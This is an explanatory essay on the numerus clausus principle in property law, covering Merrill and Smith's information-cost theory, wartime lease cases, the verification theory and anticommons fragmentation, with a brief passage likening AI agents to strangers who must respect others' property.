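# Numerus Clausus: Why Property Comes in Standard Forms, and Whether Those Forms Can Guide AI Systems

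## What the closed list is and who must read it

*Numerus clausus*, Latin for "the number is closed", is the principle that courts enforce as property only those rights that fit a limited list of recognised forms. An owner can sell a house, let it for ten years or mortgage it, because each of these transactions produces a form on the list. If an owner invents a new kind of right and sells it, a court will usually refuse to treat it as property, or will read it as the nearest recognised form. Lawyers in civil-law countries, where private law rests on a code, have long used the Latin name. Judges in common-law countries such as England and the United States do much the same thing without naming it. In *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property* (2000), the American law professors Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith borrowed the name for the common-law practice and explained it by information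 costs, meaning the work that people outside a deal must do to find out what rights it created. A short list of forms reduces that work.

### Rights against someone, rights against everyone

Contract law has no such list. Two people can promise each other almost anything, for any length of time and on terms as odd as they like, and a court will enforce the promise unless it is to commit a crime or something similar. This freedom is tolerable because a contract binds only the people who made it. Lawyers call a right that holds only against particular people a right *in personam*. A property right is a right *in rem*, which concerns a thing and binds people generally, including people who never agreed to it and have never heard of the owner.

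*The Property/Contract Interface* (Merrill and Smith, 2001) starts from two examples that the jurist Wesley Hohfeld gave in 1917. If B owes A a thousand dollars, A has a right against B and nobody else. If A owns and occupies land called Whiteacre, B and a great many other people have a duty not to walk onto it.

Albert Kocourek, writing soon after Hohfeld, thought the number of people a right binds did not matter to what kind of right it is. He imagined a landowner who grants every person in the state except B a right to cross the land. The owner's right to keep people off now binds only B, yet it still looks like the same kind of right. Merrill and Smith find the example fantastical, but they take from it the point that two features of ownership normally occur together and can occur separately. In the ordinary case, the duty falls on a very large number of people, and no one could list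 them all. A company that signs the same standard contract with ten thousand customers also deals with many people, but it can name them all. A landlord whose tenant may one day pass the lease to somebody else deals with a single person whose name nobody yet knows.

Hohfeld also thought of a right in rem as a collection of separate rights, one against each person. The philosopher of law J. E. Penner objected that this leaves out the thing owned. If A sells the land to B, all the neighbours and passers-by now owe their duties to B instead of A, without having to learn of the sale or know who A and B are. They owe the duty through the land, to whoever owns it. Merrill and Smith accept the objection and add that, just as each owner has a right against an indefinite number of people, each of those people must leave alone the things of an indefinite number of owners. This is bearable partly because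 the duties are negative. Ownership only requires other people to leave the thing alone, whereas a contract can require someone to do something, such as sing in an opera.

### The main forms

The list varies slightly by country and by how one counts the forms, but a reader needs to know only a handful of them to follow the arguments about the list.

- Full ownership of land, which common lawyers call the fee simple. It has no end date, and the owner can use the land, sell it, give it away or leave it by will.
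- A life estate, which gives someone the land until they die. It then goes to whoever holds the next interest, and the life tenant has no say in who that is.
- A lease, which gives a tenant possession for a time, normally for rent, after which the land returns to the landlord.
- Co-ownership, in which several people hold the same thing at once. There are a few fixed varieties. In a joint tenancy the survivors take a dead owner's share; in a tenancy in common the share passes to that owner's heirs.
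- An easement, a limited right to use land that someone else owns, such as a right of way across a neighbour's field.
- A security interest, which lets a lender take or sell a thing if the borrower fails to pay. A mortgage is the familiar example.

Common-law countries also rely heavily on the trust, in which a trustee holds the title in a simple form and manages the property for the benefit of others. The founder of the trust can arrange their shares in much more elaborate ways.

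The comparative lawyer Bernard Rudden, whom Merrill and Smith quote, put the number of property forms in the non-feudal systems he knew at fewer than a dozen. Merrill and Smith count rather more in American law, but note that everyday legal practice uses only two of the estates in land, the fee simple and the lease for a fixed term. England's Law of Property Act 1925, in the passage reproduced in Estates Gazette's *Prudential Assurance Co Ltd v London Residuary Body and others*, similarly allows just two estates in land at law: the fee simple absolute in possession and the "term of years absolute", which is a lease. The list is shorter still for movable goods. For example, an American owner apparently cannot attach an easement to a chair.

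### A lease for the duration of the war

The closed list is easiest to see when an agreement doesn't fit any of the forms on it. In wartime, a landlord and a tenant agree that the tenant will have a house "for the duration of the war". Both understand and want the bargain, and it would raise no difficulty as a contract.

American law, however, has only four kinds of lease. A term of years ends on a fixed date. A periodic tenancy runs from week to week, month to month or year to year until one side gives notice. A tenancy at will lasts only as long as both sides want it to. A tenancy at sufferance arises when a tenant stays after the right to be there has ended. The date a war will end isn't known in advance, so the agreement is not a term of years. Merrill and Smith report that most courts have therefore picked the closest of the remaining kinds, treating the agreement as a periodic tenancy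 if the tenant pays rent at regular intervals and as a tenancy at will if not. Either way, the tenant loses the assurance of a home until the war ends, which was the purpose of the agreement.

English law reached the same result in 1944. A tenant had sublet a house, with "furnished for duration" written in the rent book. Counsel argued that the term was valid because its length, though uncertain at the start, would become certain when the war ended. Lord Greene, in the judgment quoted in e-lawresources' *Lace v Chantler*, held that the length of a lease must be known when it takes effect. That left a weekly tenancy, which either side could end with a week's notice.

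The same reasoning could cause a business to lose its premises. In *National Bellas Hess, Inc. v. Kalis* (1951), an Eighth Circuit case, a company leased real estate in Kansas City from October 1943 until sixty days after the signing of the peace treaty with Germany or Japan, whichever came later. In July 1950, the owner asked a court to declare the lease invalid. The company replied that peace treaties were bound to come. The judges assumed this was true but held that it made no difference, because a tenancy for years in Missouri needs a definite end date, and an event certain to happen at an unknown time does not supply one. They agreed that the company had been a tenant at will since October 1944.

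Some courts have upheld wartime leases. In *Smith's Transfer & Storage Co. v. Hawkins* (1946), from the District of Columbia, the tenant tried to escape a lease by arguing that a clause extending it to the end of the war had no effect. The court thought the war was certain to end, so it found a valid estate for years and made the tenant pay two more months' rent. The Arkansas Supreme Court had taken a similar view of a lease for the period of the First World War. These decisions are less of an exception than they look because, as Merrill and Smith point out, courts in this minority generally stretched the definition of a term of years to cover wartime leases, rather than declaring that landlords and tenants may make up new kinds of lease.

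A competent lawyer could have avoided all this with one change of wording. A lease "for fifty years unless the war ends sooner" is a term of years with a condition that can end it early, which the law allows. The result is the same unless the war lasts more than fifty years. The Attorney-General, Sir Donald Somervell, told the House of Commons in July 1944 that the parties could have had exactly what they wanted by choosing a fixed period, whether ten years or 999, and giving each side the right to end it when the war did (Hansard, 1944). Many had not known this, some because they had not consulted a solicitor. The Government's Bill turned leases "for the duration" into ten-year leases that either side could end, normally on a month's notice, once the war was over.

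Merrill and Smith argue that the rule, which legal commentators have called a triumph of form over substance, is an empty formality only if an outsider finds the two versions equally easy to understand. They have a point, because the fifty-year lease gives the latest date on which the tenant can still be there, and the original wording gives no date. The Commons debate also showed how much "the end of the war" left open. It might mean the end of the war in Europe or of the whole war. It might also mean the day the fighting stopped or the ratification of peace treaties, which is when a state of war ends in international law and could be years later. The Bill left the date to a government order. Still, the fifty-year lease contains the same vague phrase, so it improves on the original only by adding an outer limit. The workaround also benefits people with good lawyers, as Merrill and Smith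 acknowledge when they describe the list as a possible trap for the unwary.

### What the list leaves free

The law standardises the legal content of a property right, including how long it lasts, whether the holder can sell it and who inherits it. It doesn't standardise the property itself, so an owner can divide a field into any shape, build a barn or a cinema on it, and ask any price. The law also allows some variety in the conditions that start or end a right. For example, a gift of land can depend on a child reaching twenty-one or a widow not remarrying. Merrill and Smith suggest that the law standardises legal content but not physical features because people can see the size of a field or the colour of a watch, but not a life estate.

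The list of forms also differs from any limit on what people can own. Van Erp (2017) argues in *Ownership of Digital Assets and the Numerus Clausus of Legal Objects* that the law has two closed lists, one of rights and one of the objects to which those rights can attach. The two interact in Dutch law, where the code defines ownership as the most complete right in a *physical* thing. A person who holds every possible power over something non-physical therefore has an entitlement to it but does not, strictly, own it.

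The law can recognise new kinds of object as property without recognising new kinds of property right. English law traditionally sorted personal property into things in possession, meaning tangible goods, and things in action, meaning claims such as debts that a holder enforces through the courts. The Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* explains that crypto-tokens fitted neither category comfortably. The UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, passed on 2 December 2025, provides that a thing can be the object of personal property rights even if it belongs to neither category. The Act does not let the holder of a token invent a new kind of right in it.

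### The two strangers

A stranger here is anyone who is bound by a property right but took no part in creating it. Merrill and Smith observe that strangers look into other people's rights either to acquire them or to avoid violating them.

Suppose the house on the fifty-year lease also carries a mortgage, and a neighbour has a right of way through the garden. Someone thinking of buying the house is a prospective acquirer, and so is a bank thinking of lending against it. Both need to know nearly everything about the rights in the house, including when the tenant must leave, how much the owner owes and where the path runs. A courier with a parcel for the house next door is a duty-bearer, who wants only to avoid doing wrong. The courier needs to know that this house belongs to somebody else and that nobody has invited couriers in, but hardly needs to know whether the person in the kitchen is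 an owner, a life tenant or a tenant for the duration. Most of us are duty-bearers towards almost everything we pass in a day and prospective acquirers only occasionally, but the closed list binds the parties to a deal for the sake of both groups.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or software, often over many steps, on someone's behalf. It may edit files, send payments, rent computing power or log in to other companies' machines. Most of what it touches belongs to people who are not its user and have made no agreement with it. The law puts the duty to respect their property on the people and companies behind the agent, because the agent is not a legal person. But the agent is what encounters the file or server, often with no human watching, so it has to do the reading. An agent sent to buy a domain name or a second-hand car is in the position of a prospective acquirer.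 In the rest of its work, it is in the courier's position and has to tell from the available signs what it must leave alone.

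## The information-cost theory of Merrill and Smith

Finding out what rights other people hold takes time and money. Merrill and Smith call this the measurement cost of a property right. A buyer pays a lawyer to look into the seller's title, and a neighbour who wants to build a wall checks where the boundary runs to avoid being sued. A sensible buyer or neighbour stops checking when another hour's work would cost more than the mistakes it is likely to prevent.

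The theory concerns what happens to information costs when an owner invents an unusual right. It starts from Lord Brougham's remark in *Keppell v Bailey* (1834) that buyers could hardly know what they were getting if owners were free to make up new ways of holding land. English writers later took the word "fancy" from the same judgment and used it to mean a custom property right that is not one of the standard forms.

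### The Monday watch

Merrill and Smith give the example of a hundred people who each own a watch. One of them, A, wants to sell B the right to use A's watch on Mondays, while A keeps it for the rest of the week. A can do this by contract. A could also sell B the whole watch, a life estate in it or a share as co-owner, since these are recognised forms. But in Merrill and Smith's view, A cannot sell B the Monday use as a property right that would bind anyone who later bought the watch.

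Suppose the law did allow it, and people heard that one of the hundred owners had sold a Monday right, but not which one. Anyone thinking of buying a watch from any of them would have to find out whether it came with the right to use it on Mondays. Every watch would be slightly more trouble to buy, including the ninety-nine whose owners had nothing to do with the deal.

In Merrill and Smith's example, the Monday right is worth $10 to A, but its existence adds $1 of checking cost for each of the hundred owners. A bears only $1 of that cost and so gains $9. The other ninety-nine owners together lose $99, leaving society $90 worse off overall.

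A will therefore sell the right whenever it is worth more than $1 to A, although society gains only if it is worth more than $100. In general, if there are *n* owners and each bears a checking cost of *c*, the creator of a fancy worth *b* goes ahead when *b* is greater than *c*, but society gains only when *b* is greater than *n* × *c*. As the market grows, so does the range of fancies that benefit their creators but leave society worse off.

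The ninety-nine could in principle pay A to drop the plan, since they stand to lose $99 and A would settle for a little over $9. But they would have to find one another, agree who pays what and collect the money, which would almost certainly cost more than they could save. A similar problem arises on a congested road, where each driver gets the whole benefit of the trip but bears only a small part of the delay it causes.

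### Which costs come back to the seller

The deal between A and B could hurt three groups of people. A and B might regret it, for example if B sells the Monday right to somebody A can't stand. Their successors, who later buy A's or B's interest in this watch, will have to live with the arrangement. The third group is the rest of the market, which includes buyers and sellers of other watches, as well as a jeweller who takes watches in for repair and anyone else who might violate an owner's rights.

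Merrill and Smith argue that only the costs to the rest of the market can justify a ban. If the prospect of an awkward new co-user makes the other six days less valuable, A can foresee this and ask B for more money. A later buyer who dislikes a watch without Mondays will offer less for it, so the watch loses value as soon as A sells the Monday right. A bears these costs through the price and can take them into account. But A never deals with the buyers of the other ninety-nine watches, and their losses don't reduce the price A receives.

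A might misjudge what later buyers will pay. But the law doesn't usually protect people from bad deals over their own property, and an owner who may smash a watch can presumably also reduce its value by sharing it unwisely. Officials are unlikely to predict these losses better than the people making the deal. Even if they could, a milder rule would be enough, such as a presumption against time-shares that the parties could agree to set aside. This reasoning also leads Merrill and Smith to reject the view that the list exists to stop ownership from splintering, since the law lets a watch have any number of co-owners.

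### How much extra checking would there be?

The example has a weak legal basis. In *Property and Information*, Schroeder and Carlson (2025) report finding no case in which a court refused to enforce a time-share in a watch. They did find a start-up that sold something like one in 2014, offering customers a new luxury watch every couple of months for an annual fee. Merrill and Smith cite no such case either. They rely on the statutes that created time-shares, which appear to cover only real estate. They admit that the case law on unusual rights in movable goods is thin.

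The start-up is a weak counterexample, however. Its customers seem to be renting a series of watches, with contractual rights against the company but no obvious right against anyone who bought a watch from it. The ban on Monday watches is therefore a plausible reading of American law, but neither side can cite a court decision on the question.

A more damaging objection concerns the $1. Anyone who buys a watch already runs the risk that it is stolen or that the seller is only renting it. Schroeder and Carlson ask what significant cost one more possible defect in title would add for a buyer who has to check for these anyway. They have a point, and the existing list of forms strengthens it. The seller might already be a life tenant or one of several co-owners, so a careful buyer has to ask whether the watch is entirely the seller's to sell. An honest answer would also reveal a Monday right.

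The $1 figure is also hard to reconcile with Merrill and Smith's own account of how people measure. If losing Mondays would cost a buyer $10, and one watch in a hundred lacks them, the expected loss is ten cents, and no sensible buyer would spend $1 to avoid it.

The theory is easier to defend if owners can create any right they like. Merrill and Smith worry less about Monday rights in particular than about the chance that a watch might carry restrictions of a kind "no one has yet thought of". A buyer can estimate the likelihood of a known kind of restriction and perhaps insure against it, but both are hard to do for an unknown kind. The seller's promise that there are no such restrictions helps only if the seller can pay when the promise turns out to be false, and Schroeder and Carlson themselves say that buyers cannot count on this.

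Schroeder and Carlson also argue that the mere possibility of a fancy creates the cost. If the law allowed Monday rights, buyers would have to ask about them even if A never sold one, so it makes little sense to blame A's sale for the cost. This is mostly right, but buyers will presumably check harder as Monday rights become more common, so each sale adds some cost, though probably much less than $99. The comparison with a congested road therefore overstates the harm any one owner does.

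The objection leaves a case for having a list, but it changes how the costs and benefits are calculated. Suppose that permitting Monday rights costs each of the hundred owners $1, however many people use them. If only A wants one, permission costs $100 and brings a benefit of $10. If ten owners want one and each values it at $10, costs and benefits are equal, and with twenty such owners the law ought to allow it. A lawmaker would have to estimate how many people want a proposed form and how much checking it would cause across the market. Merrill and Smith's more general model applies the same comparison to the whole list.

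### The best number of forms

If checking were the only concern, the law would recognise a single form, presumably full ownership, and strangers would have very little to find out. But without leases or mortgages, many people would be unable to do what they reasonably wanted with their property. The frustration cost is what the parties lose when the law refuses the right they wanted. Merrill and Smith argue that the law should minimise the total of measurement costs (including strangers' mistakes), frustration costs and the cost of running the system.

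Their model puts the number of forms, *p*, along the horizontal axis of a graph. It runs from zero to the number that would emerge if everyone could invent their own. The model assumes that the law adopts the simplest and most widely useful forms first, so full ownership comes near the beginning and specialised interests come later. Two curves then show what each additional form does:

- *M(p)* is the extra measurement cost. It rises, because later forms are more complicated and fewer people use them, which leaves fewer deals over which to spread the effort of learning how they work.
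- *F(p)* is the saving in frustration costs. It falls, because later forms serve rarer purposes.

The law should keep adding forms as long as *F(p)* is greater than *M(p)*, and stop at the number *p\** where the two are equal. Suppose a sixth form would save its users $5 million a year and cost everyone else $3 million in checking, while a seventh would save $3 million and cost $4 million. The law should then have six forms.

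Merrill and Smith use the same graph to explain the difference between property and contract. Contracts serve such varied purposes that restricting people to a few standard terms would frustrate many of those purposes. The curve for the savings from additional forms is therefore higher for contracts and crosses the measurement curve further to the right. For simplicity, they draw a single measurement curve for both, although they expect contracts, if anything, to burden outsiders less.

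A person who can't create a non-standard property right might be able to use contracts instead. A developer who wants every house on an estate to stay beige could have each buyer promise to paint it beige and to get the same promise from the next buyer. This might work for a chain of buyers, but no owner can sign a contract with everyone who might walk across the lawn. Contract law also becomes more standardised when it affects outsiders. For example, if someone leaves goods with a dealer who sells them to an innocent customer, the American commercial code applies a fixed rule that gives the customer ownership.

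Merrill and Smith claim only that a closed list with a fair number of forms comes closer to the optimum than a single compulsory form or complete freedom would. This is a modest claim, since a list of five forms and a list of fifty would both lie between those extremes. They do not claim that the present number of forms is the best one, and nobody has measured either curve.

Smith later made the model more realistic but harder to test. Chang and Smith (2015) point out in *The Numerus Clausus Principle, Property Customs, and the Emergence of New Property* that a legal system can keep the number of forms constant while making each one more elaborate. They therefore propose that the horizontal axis include the complexity of the forms as well as their number, so counting a country's forms no longer shows where it stands on the graph. The model is more useful for predicting whether the list should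 grow or shrink when costs change.

### Building blocks

Merrill and Smith argue that a short list of forms is tolerable because people can combine the forms to serve many purposes, as they combine words in a language. Some rules of grammar can be applied again to their own results. "Chris is sick" can become "Pat said that Chris is sick", then "Leslie believed that Pat said that Chris is sick", and so on without limit. Similarly, a tenant can grant a sublease, and the subtenant can grant another. An owner can divide a field and then divide the pieces, and several people can share any of the resulting interests. A lawyer who knows the basic forms can work out what such a combination means, just as an English speaker can understand a sentence they have never heard before.

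The wartime lease "for fifty years unless the war ends sooner" is one of these combinations. It requires more planning than writing down what the parties want, but Merrill and Smith see an advantage in the extra expense, which works like a tax on pollution. People who badly want an unusual arrangement will pay a lawyer to build it from standard parts, and those who care less will settle for something simpler.

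The history of the condominium suggests that combining forms can be harder than this. In a condominium, each resident owns a flat and shares ownership of the common areas. Merrill and Smith think that lawyers might have assembled one from existing forms, but American condominiums emerged only in the 1960s, when nearly every state passed a law authorising them. The trigger seems to have been federal mortgage insurance, which was available only if state law authorised the arrangement, so property law may not have been the only obstacle. Still, condominiums became popular very quickly once statutes provided for them, and we would expect to find more from before the statutes if they had been easy to create with existing forms.

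The comparison with language also works less well outside the common-law world. Most civil-law systems have no formal equivalent of the interests that follow a life estate, and they treat trusts as contracts, which makes trusts much less flexible. Chang and Smith accept that many arguments made for American law therefore do not readily apply in the countries that state the closed list most explicitly. In Taiwan and China, for instance, a living owner who wants to give a relative a secure home for life cannot create a life estate and has to use a lease, which binds outsiders only to a limited extent. Chang and Smith still believe the theory explains why civil-law countries standardise property, but they think a strict closed list leaves those countries with too few forms.

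### What happens when information gets cheaper

Suppose a country sets up a public register of interests in land. Strangers can now find out more easily who holds what, so the measurement curve shifts downwards. The savings curve stays where it is, because people's purposes have not changed. The two curves cross further to the right, so the best number of forms goes up. Merrill and Smith therefore predict that registers and any technology that makes it easier to give notice of a right will lead the law to allow more forms.

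Merrill and Smith give the example of American law, which once strictly limited the kinds of security interest that a lender could take in goods and loosened those limits when lenders could give notice by filing in a public record. They also expected digital technology to weaken the list, because a seller of digital content can easily attach a notice of the restrictions on it. But they added that a notice that is easy to supply may not be easy to process.

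A more detailed example comes from Taiwan, where people put up many buildings without permits from the 1950s on. The owners couldn't enter these buildings in the land register, and under the civil code ownership passes only by registration. People still bought and sold them in large numbers. At the end of 2013, about 590,000 illegal constructions, some of them only extensions, were awaiting demolition. The Supreme Court held repeatedly that the buyer of an unregistered building did not become its owner but did acquire a "right of de facto disposal", which does not appear in the code.

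Chang and Smith believe the courts did this mainly because the information was easy to get. A building has doors and locks, so it is fairly easy to see who controls it. The tax authority also kept a list of illegal buildings in order to tax them, and buyers could use it in place of the land register. This fits the prediction. But refusing to recognise the sales would also have upset a great many completed deals, so the frustration cost of allowing no new property rights was unusually high. Either easily available information or high frustration costs would push a court towards recognising a new right, and we cannot separate their effects using a single case.

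English history shows another difficulty in testing the prediction. Nineteenth-century reformers complained about the cost of investigating titles to land, and they proposed both a general register and a simpler set of interests. Merrill and Smith note that the reformers thought the two remedies could work together. A country may therefore shorten its list of interests when it introduces a register, because the same people are campaigning for both. This is consistent with the model if the old list was much too long, but a longer list could also be consistent with it, so testing the model requires an independent way to tell what the optimal length was.

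### Notice, habit and private standards

Registers also raise a problem for the theory. If people can look up what rights exist, it's not obvious why the law should limit those rights. The libertarian legal scholar Richard Epstein argued in 1982 that landowners should be free to create whatever restrictions they like, as long as they record them. Buyers would know about the restrictions and pay less for the land, so the cost would fall on the owner who created them.

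Merrill and Smith reply that Epstein leaves out the effect on the rest of the market. Someone has to read and understand each notice, and a search of the land records can be long and prone to error. A buyer who knows that the records may contain unusual restrictions of any kind has to read them more carefully, even if the land turns out to have none.

The strength of this reply depends on the register. In much of the United States, the public records are a collection of deeds that a buyer's lawyer has to piece together, and the possibility of strange rights makes that harder. Under the Torrens system, in which the register comes closer to settling who owns what, a buyer should be able to look up one plot and see whether any unusual rights affect it. If none do, the unusual rights that people have created elsewhere have added very little to that buyer's work. Epstein's proposal is therefore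 fairly persuasive for land with a good register. It doesn't help with watches, because most movable goods, unlike cars, have no register.

Owners might mostly choose standard forms even without being told to. An owner who wants to sell easily has good reason to keep the title simple, and companies that issue shares to the public tend to standardise them. Merrill and Smith accept this, but they think families and small businesses often care more about a particular goal, such as keeping a farm in the family, than about resale. A handful of such owners could cause trouble for everyone else, even if nearly all property took a standard form.

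Merrill and Smith illustrate this with weights. An American company that sells goods by the kilogram will mainly inconvenience itself, but one that sells them by a "pound" weighing 1.2 ordinary pounds will make people doubt every other seller's pounds. Similarly, it is a crime in England and Wales to deface a banknote but not to destroy one, because only a defaced note can confuse people.

The odd pound causes trouble, however, because its name is misleading. Schroeder and Carlson treat the example, which Smith used again in later work, as a matter of fraud. The law could deal with it by requiring new names for new units. That would not answer the objection Hansmann and Kraakman (2001) make in *Property, Contract, and Verifiability*, that adding new terms to a language does not make the existing ones less useful. Merrill and Smith concede that everyday language needs no authority to keep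 out new words, and they place property closer to weights and measures. That comparison works when a stranger might mistake a fancy for an ordinary right, as a buyer might with a watch that looks like any other, but it is much less convincing when the fancy carries a clear label that everybody sees.

Private organisations might supply such labels. A trade association could certify that a watch comes with full ownership, much as a brand name indicates quality. Merrill and Smith doubt this would work for most property, because the benefit to any one owner would be small, buyers would have to learn which certifier to trust, and the state would still have to protect the labels against forgery. They mention the mining camps of the American gold rush, where miners ran their own system of claims for a while but eventually sought the government's help.

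They also point out that governments have supplied the basic forms of property in almost every known legal system, and take this as indirect evidence that governments do it best. This evidence is weak because governments also run the courts that enforce property rights, so we would expect them to decide which rights to enforce even if a private body could have drawn up a better list. The practical reasons are stronger, at least for cheap and scattered goods. Private certification would be easier for goods that one organisation already handles, physically or by computer.

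### Why change should come from legislatures

The optimal number of forms changes over time, so someone must be able to alter the list. The closed list prevents owners from doing this, and in its strict form it prevents judges too. Merrill and Smith defend leaving the job to legislatures, mainly because a statute is easier for strangers to learn about than a change made by courts.

A statute sets out the new rule in one text and applies throughout the state or country. Legislators can also specify from the start who may hold the new right, how long it lasts and what happens to anyone who violates it. Judges can decide only the dispute before them, so they may need many years and several cases to answer the same questions. Statutes are also hard to pass, which keeps changes infrequent and gives people time to learn the rules.

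The American right of publicity, which lets celebrities control the commercial use of their image, shows what can happen otherwise. By 2000, courts in seventeen states had recognised it, and ten more states had it only by statute. Its scope varied so much from state to state that the American Bar Association proposed a uniform federal law.

Legislatures can also protect people who relied on the old rules. At common law, a widow had dower, a life estate in a third of her husband's land, and a widower had a similar right in all of his wife's land. When American legislatures abolished these rights, they typically gave the surviving spouse outright ownership of a share of the estate instead. A court would have struggled to arrange such an exchange. Merrill and Smith acknowledge that this advantage has less to do with information, although people who fear sudden changes in the law may spend money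 trying to predict them.

An obvious objection is that legislatures are slow and listen to lobbyists. Merrill and Smith respond that lobbyists gain little from a new form of property, because it creates no wealth until somebody invests in using it. The constitutional duty to compensate owners also makes it hard to enrich one group by abolishing another's rights. They add that courts can favour local interests too, as when Tennessee's courts recognised a right of publicity that benefited Nashville musicians and the estate of Elvis Presley at the expense of consumers elsewhere. They admit, however, that the comparison between courts and legislatures is inconclusive.

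Smith has since accepted a somewhat larger role for courts. Chang and Smith argue that it is not always best to let only statutes create property forms. They would let courts recognise a form that people already use widely, provided outsiders can understand it without too much effort. South Korea has allowed customary law to create property forms since 1958, and Taiwan has done so since 2009. Chang and Smith think court recognition matters most in civil-law countries, where the codes started with few forms and people have less scope to combine them.

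## Rival theories: verification, fragmentation and political authority

Merrill and Smith's theory starts from the difficulty of understanding an unusual right. But a buyer can understand a right and still not know whether anybody holds it. Most people know roughly what a mortgage is, for example, but a seller may hide one from a house buyer. The American law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman build their theory on this second problem. In *Property, Contract, and Verification* (2002), they argue that the law restricts property rights to help people verify who owns the rights on offer, not to standardise them.

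### Possession, labels and registers

Hansmann and Kraakman think the law is stricter about property than about contracts because rights in property are harder to verify once it changes hands. Suppose A sells a painting to B but keeps the right to stop anyone altering it, and B later sells the painting to C. A can't tell whether B told C about the restriction, C can't tell whether B described it honestly, and a judge hearing a dispute years later may not be able to tell either. A and B had no such difficulty with each other because they signed the same document. Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that standardisation can explain the law's strictness about property, since standard contract terms remain useful even though people are free to write their own.

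A verification rule sets what counts as adequate notice that someone else holds a right in a thing. Each rule imposes costs on the people who create and trade the right, on people who deal in the same kind of thing but don't want the right, and on whoever runs the system and teaches the public how it works. A new rule is worth having if the people who create and trade the right gain more than everyone else loses.

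The simplest rule is possession. Whoever holds a thing owns all of it, and handing it over transfers full ownership. This rule takes almost no effort to apply, but taken literally it would make a thief an owner, and nobody could safely lease a car to a customer or leave a coat at the cleaner's.

A label lets people keep a right in something they have handed over. The ancient Greeks put a heavy rock on mortgaged land, and leased airliners often carry a plaque recording the lease. A label is cheap and travels with the thing, but it is useless to a buyer who doesn't know what it means. It can also fall off, and an owner who wants to sell the thing as if it were unrestricted has an incentive to remove it.

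A public register is more reliable and can hold much more detail, but somebody has to pay for it. Everyone who buys the kind of property it covers must also either search it or accept the risk of not searching, even when nobody else has any rights in what they are buying.

The law can apply different rules to the same right. Hansmann and Kraakman illustrate this with an artist's right to prevent changes to a work after selling it. French artists have this right automatically and cannot sign it away. In most American states before 1990, an artist could get it only by contract, and would have had to make each buyer promise to get the same promise from the next one. A federal statute then gave artists the right unless they waived it in writing.

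### A loan on a printing press

Suppose a printing company owns a press worth $100,000 and wants to borrow $60,000 against it. The company has to keep the press because it needs to print to repay the loan. If possession were the only evidence of ownership, the bank could not safely rely on the press as security, because the company could sell it to someone who saw it in the workshop and had no reason to suspect a loan.

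Legal systems everywhere have a cruder fallback, in which all of a debtor's creditors share a claim on everything the debtor owns. The bank then needs to know only how much the company owes in total, but later borrowing can dilute its claim. If the company ends up owing $200,000 and owns only the press, its creditors recover half of what they are owed, and the bank gets $30,000.

A plaque on the press would help only until the company removed it. Under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the American law on secured lending, the bank can instead file a notice in a public register. The notice identifies the bank and describes the press, but the detailed terms stay in the loan agreement. A second lender who finds the notice knows to ask for that agreement. If the company fails to pay, the bank can sell the press and recover its $60,000 before the other creditors get anything.

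Suppose a thousand people a year buy used presses and each spends $20 searching the register, which costs $30,000 a year to run. The register is worth having if secured lending on presses brings borrowers and lenders more than $50,000 a year.

Once the register exists, other rights cost less to support. Suppose some owners want to sell the weekend use of a press and have the sale bind later buyers. Those buyers already search the register, so the main extra costs are reading the occasional weekend entry and making rules for how the two users treat each other. Hansmann and Kraakman therefore expect a cheap register to let owners divide rights much more finely. In their view, the land registers could have supported time-shares at modest cost, and American law was slow to recognise them because few people wanted them.

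The law broadly fits this prediction. Land has registers, and owners can divide rights in it in many ways, whereas most movable goods have no register and the law allows few divided rights in them. Another reason for the difference is that land can't move, so neighbours permanently affect the value of each other's property and have more use for rights such as easements.

### Does the law regulate notice or content?

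In Merrill and Smith's model, the law adds forms one at a time, and each new form makes a little more work for strangers. Hansmann and Kraakman think the real pattern is much less gradual. Where the law has a working system of notice, it usually lets people settle the details themselves, so a registered loan can have elaborate terms that no other loan shares. Elsewhere it may impose a single compulsory form, like the French artist's right, or make divided rights hard to create, and they find very little in between.

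The two theories also differ on whether to enforce an unusual property right that a buyer knew about. Suppose C buys A's heirloom watch knowing that B has the right to wear it at weekends. Hansmann and Kraakman think it could make sense for a court to enforce B's right, because C got what C expected. For Merrill and Smith, C's knowledge doesn't help other watch owners, whose buyers would now have to ask about rights like B's.

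The wartime leases count against the verification theory. In the 1944 English case, the crucial words were in the rent book and nobody needed help verifying them, but the court still refused to recognise the lease because the length of the term was uncertain. A register would not have changed that. Hansmann and Kraakman don't expect the law to follow their theory closely, partly because interest groups influence which rights the law supports, but that influence hardly explains a judge-made rule about the length of leases.

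Article 9 also restricts the content of the rights a borrower can give a lender. Suppose the bank has registered a claim on any equipment the printing company buys in future, and the company then buys a folding machine on credit. If the machine's seller registers a claim to it, the seller's claim comes before the bank's. The company cannot give the bank a stronger right, even if doing so would get it a cheaper loan. Hansmann and Kraakman defend this rule because it saves sellers from having to search for earlier claims. But the rule takes an option away from a few debtors so that strangers have less to check, which is very close to what Merrill and Smith have in mind. The verification theory better explains why land and secured loans allow so much variety, but it doesn't fully explain the remaining limits without standardisation.

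### Too many vetoes

A right may keep a thing from being used even if everyone understands the right and can verify it. In an anticommons, several people can each block the use of a thing, so nobody can use it unless they all agree. It is the reverse of a commons, such as an open fishing ground, where everyone can take fish and nobody can keep the others out. The American law professor Michael Heller made the idea well known in 1998 with the example of Moscow shops that stood empty because too many people had a right to block their use. According to *Complexity in Property* (Render, 2013), Heller argued in 1999 that the closed list helps to prevent this kind of fragmentation.

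The problem arises even if all the owners are sensible. *From "tragedy" to "disaster"* (Vanneste, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2006) models a resource whose owners bear no cost when other people use it. Suppose the number of units customers buy is 100 minus the total price. A single owner does best by charging 50 and selling 50 units, which brings in 2,500. If four owners each have a veto and set their prices separately, each charges 20. The total price is then 80, so customers buy only 20 units and the owners share 1,600. An owner who raises their price keeps all the extra money from each sale, but the other three bear most of the loss from the drop in sales.

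If *V* is the price at which nobody buys, *n* owners charge a total of *nV*/(*n* + 1) and sell *V*/(*n* + 1) units. As the number of owners grows, sales approach zero. In the model in *Fragmentation in Property*, underuse also increases when a thing has more fragments and when the fragments would be worth more together.

Depoorter and Vanneste, in *Putting Humpty Dumpty Back Together*, tested the idea on college students. They told each student that he or she owned one of five parts of a resource, that each part was worth $50 by itself, and that a buyer wanted some of the parts. Students then named the price they would accept for their part. Twenty students answered each version of the question. The average price was about $65 when the buyer needed any two parts, $70 for three, $76 for four and $100 for all five. A buyer who needed all five would therefore have had to pay about $500 for parts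 worth $250 by themselves.

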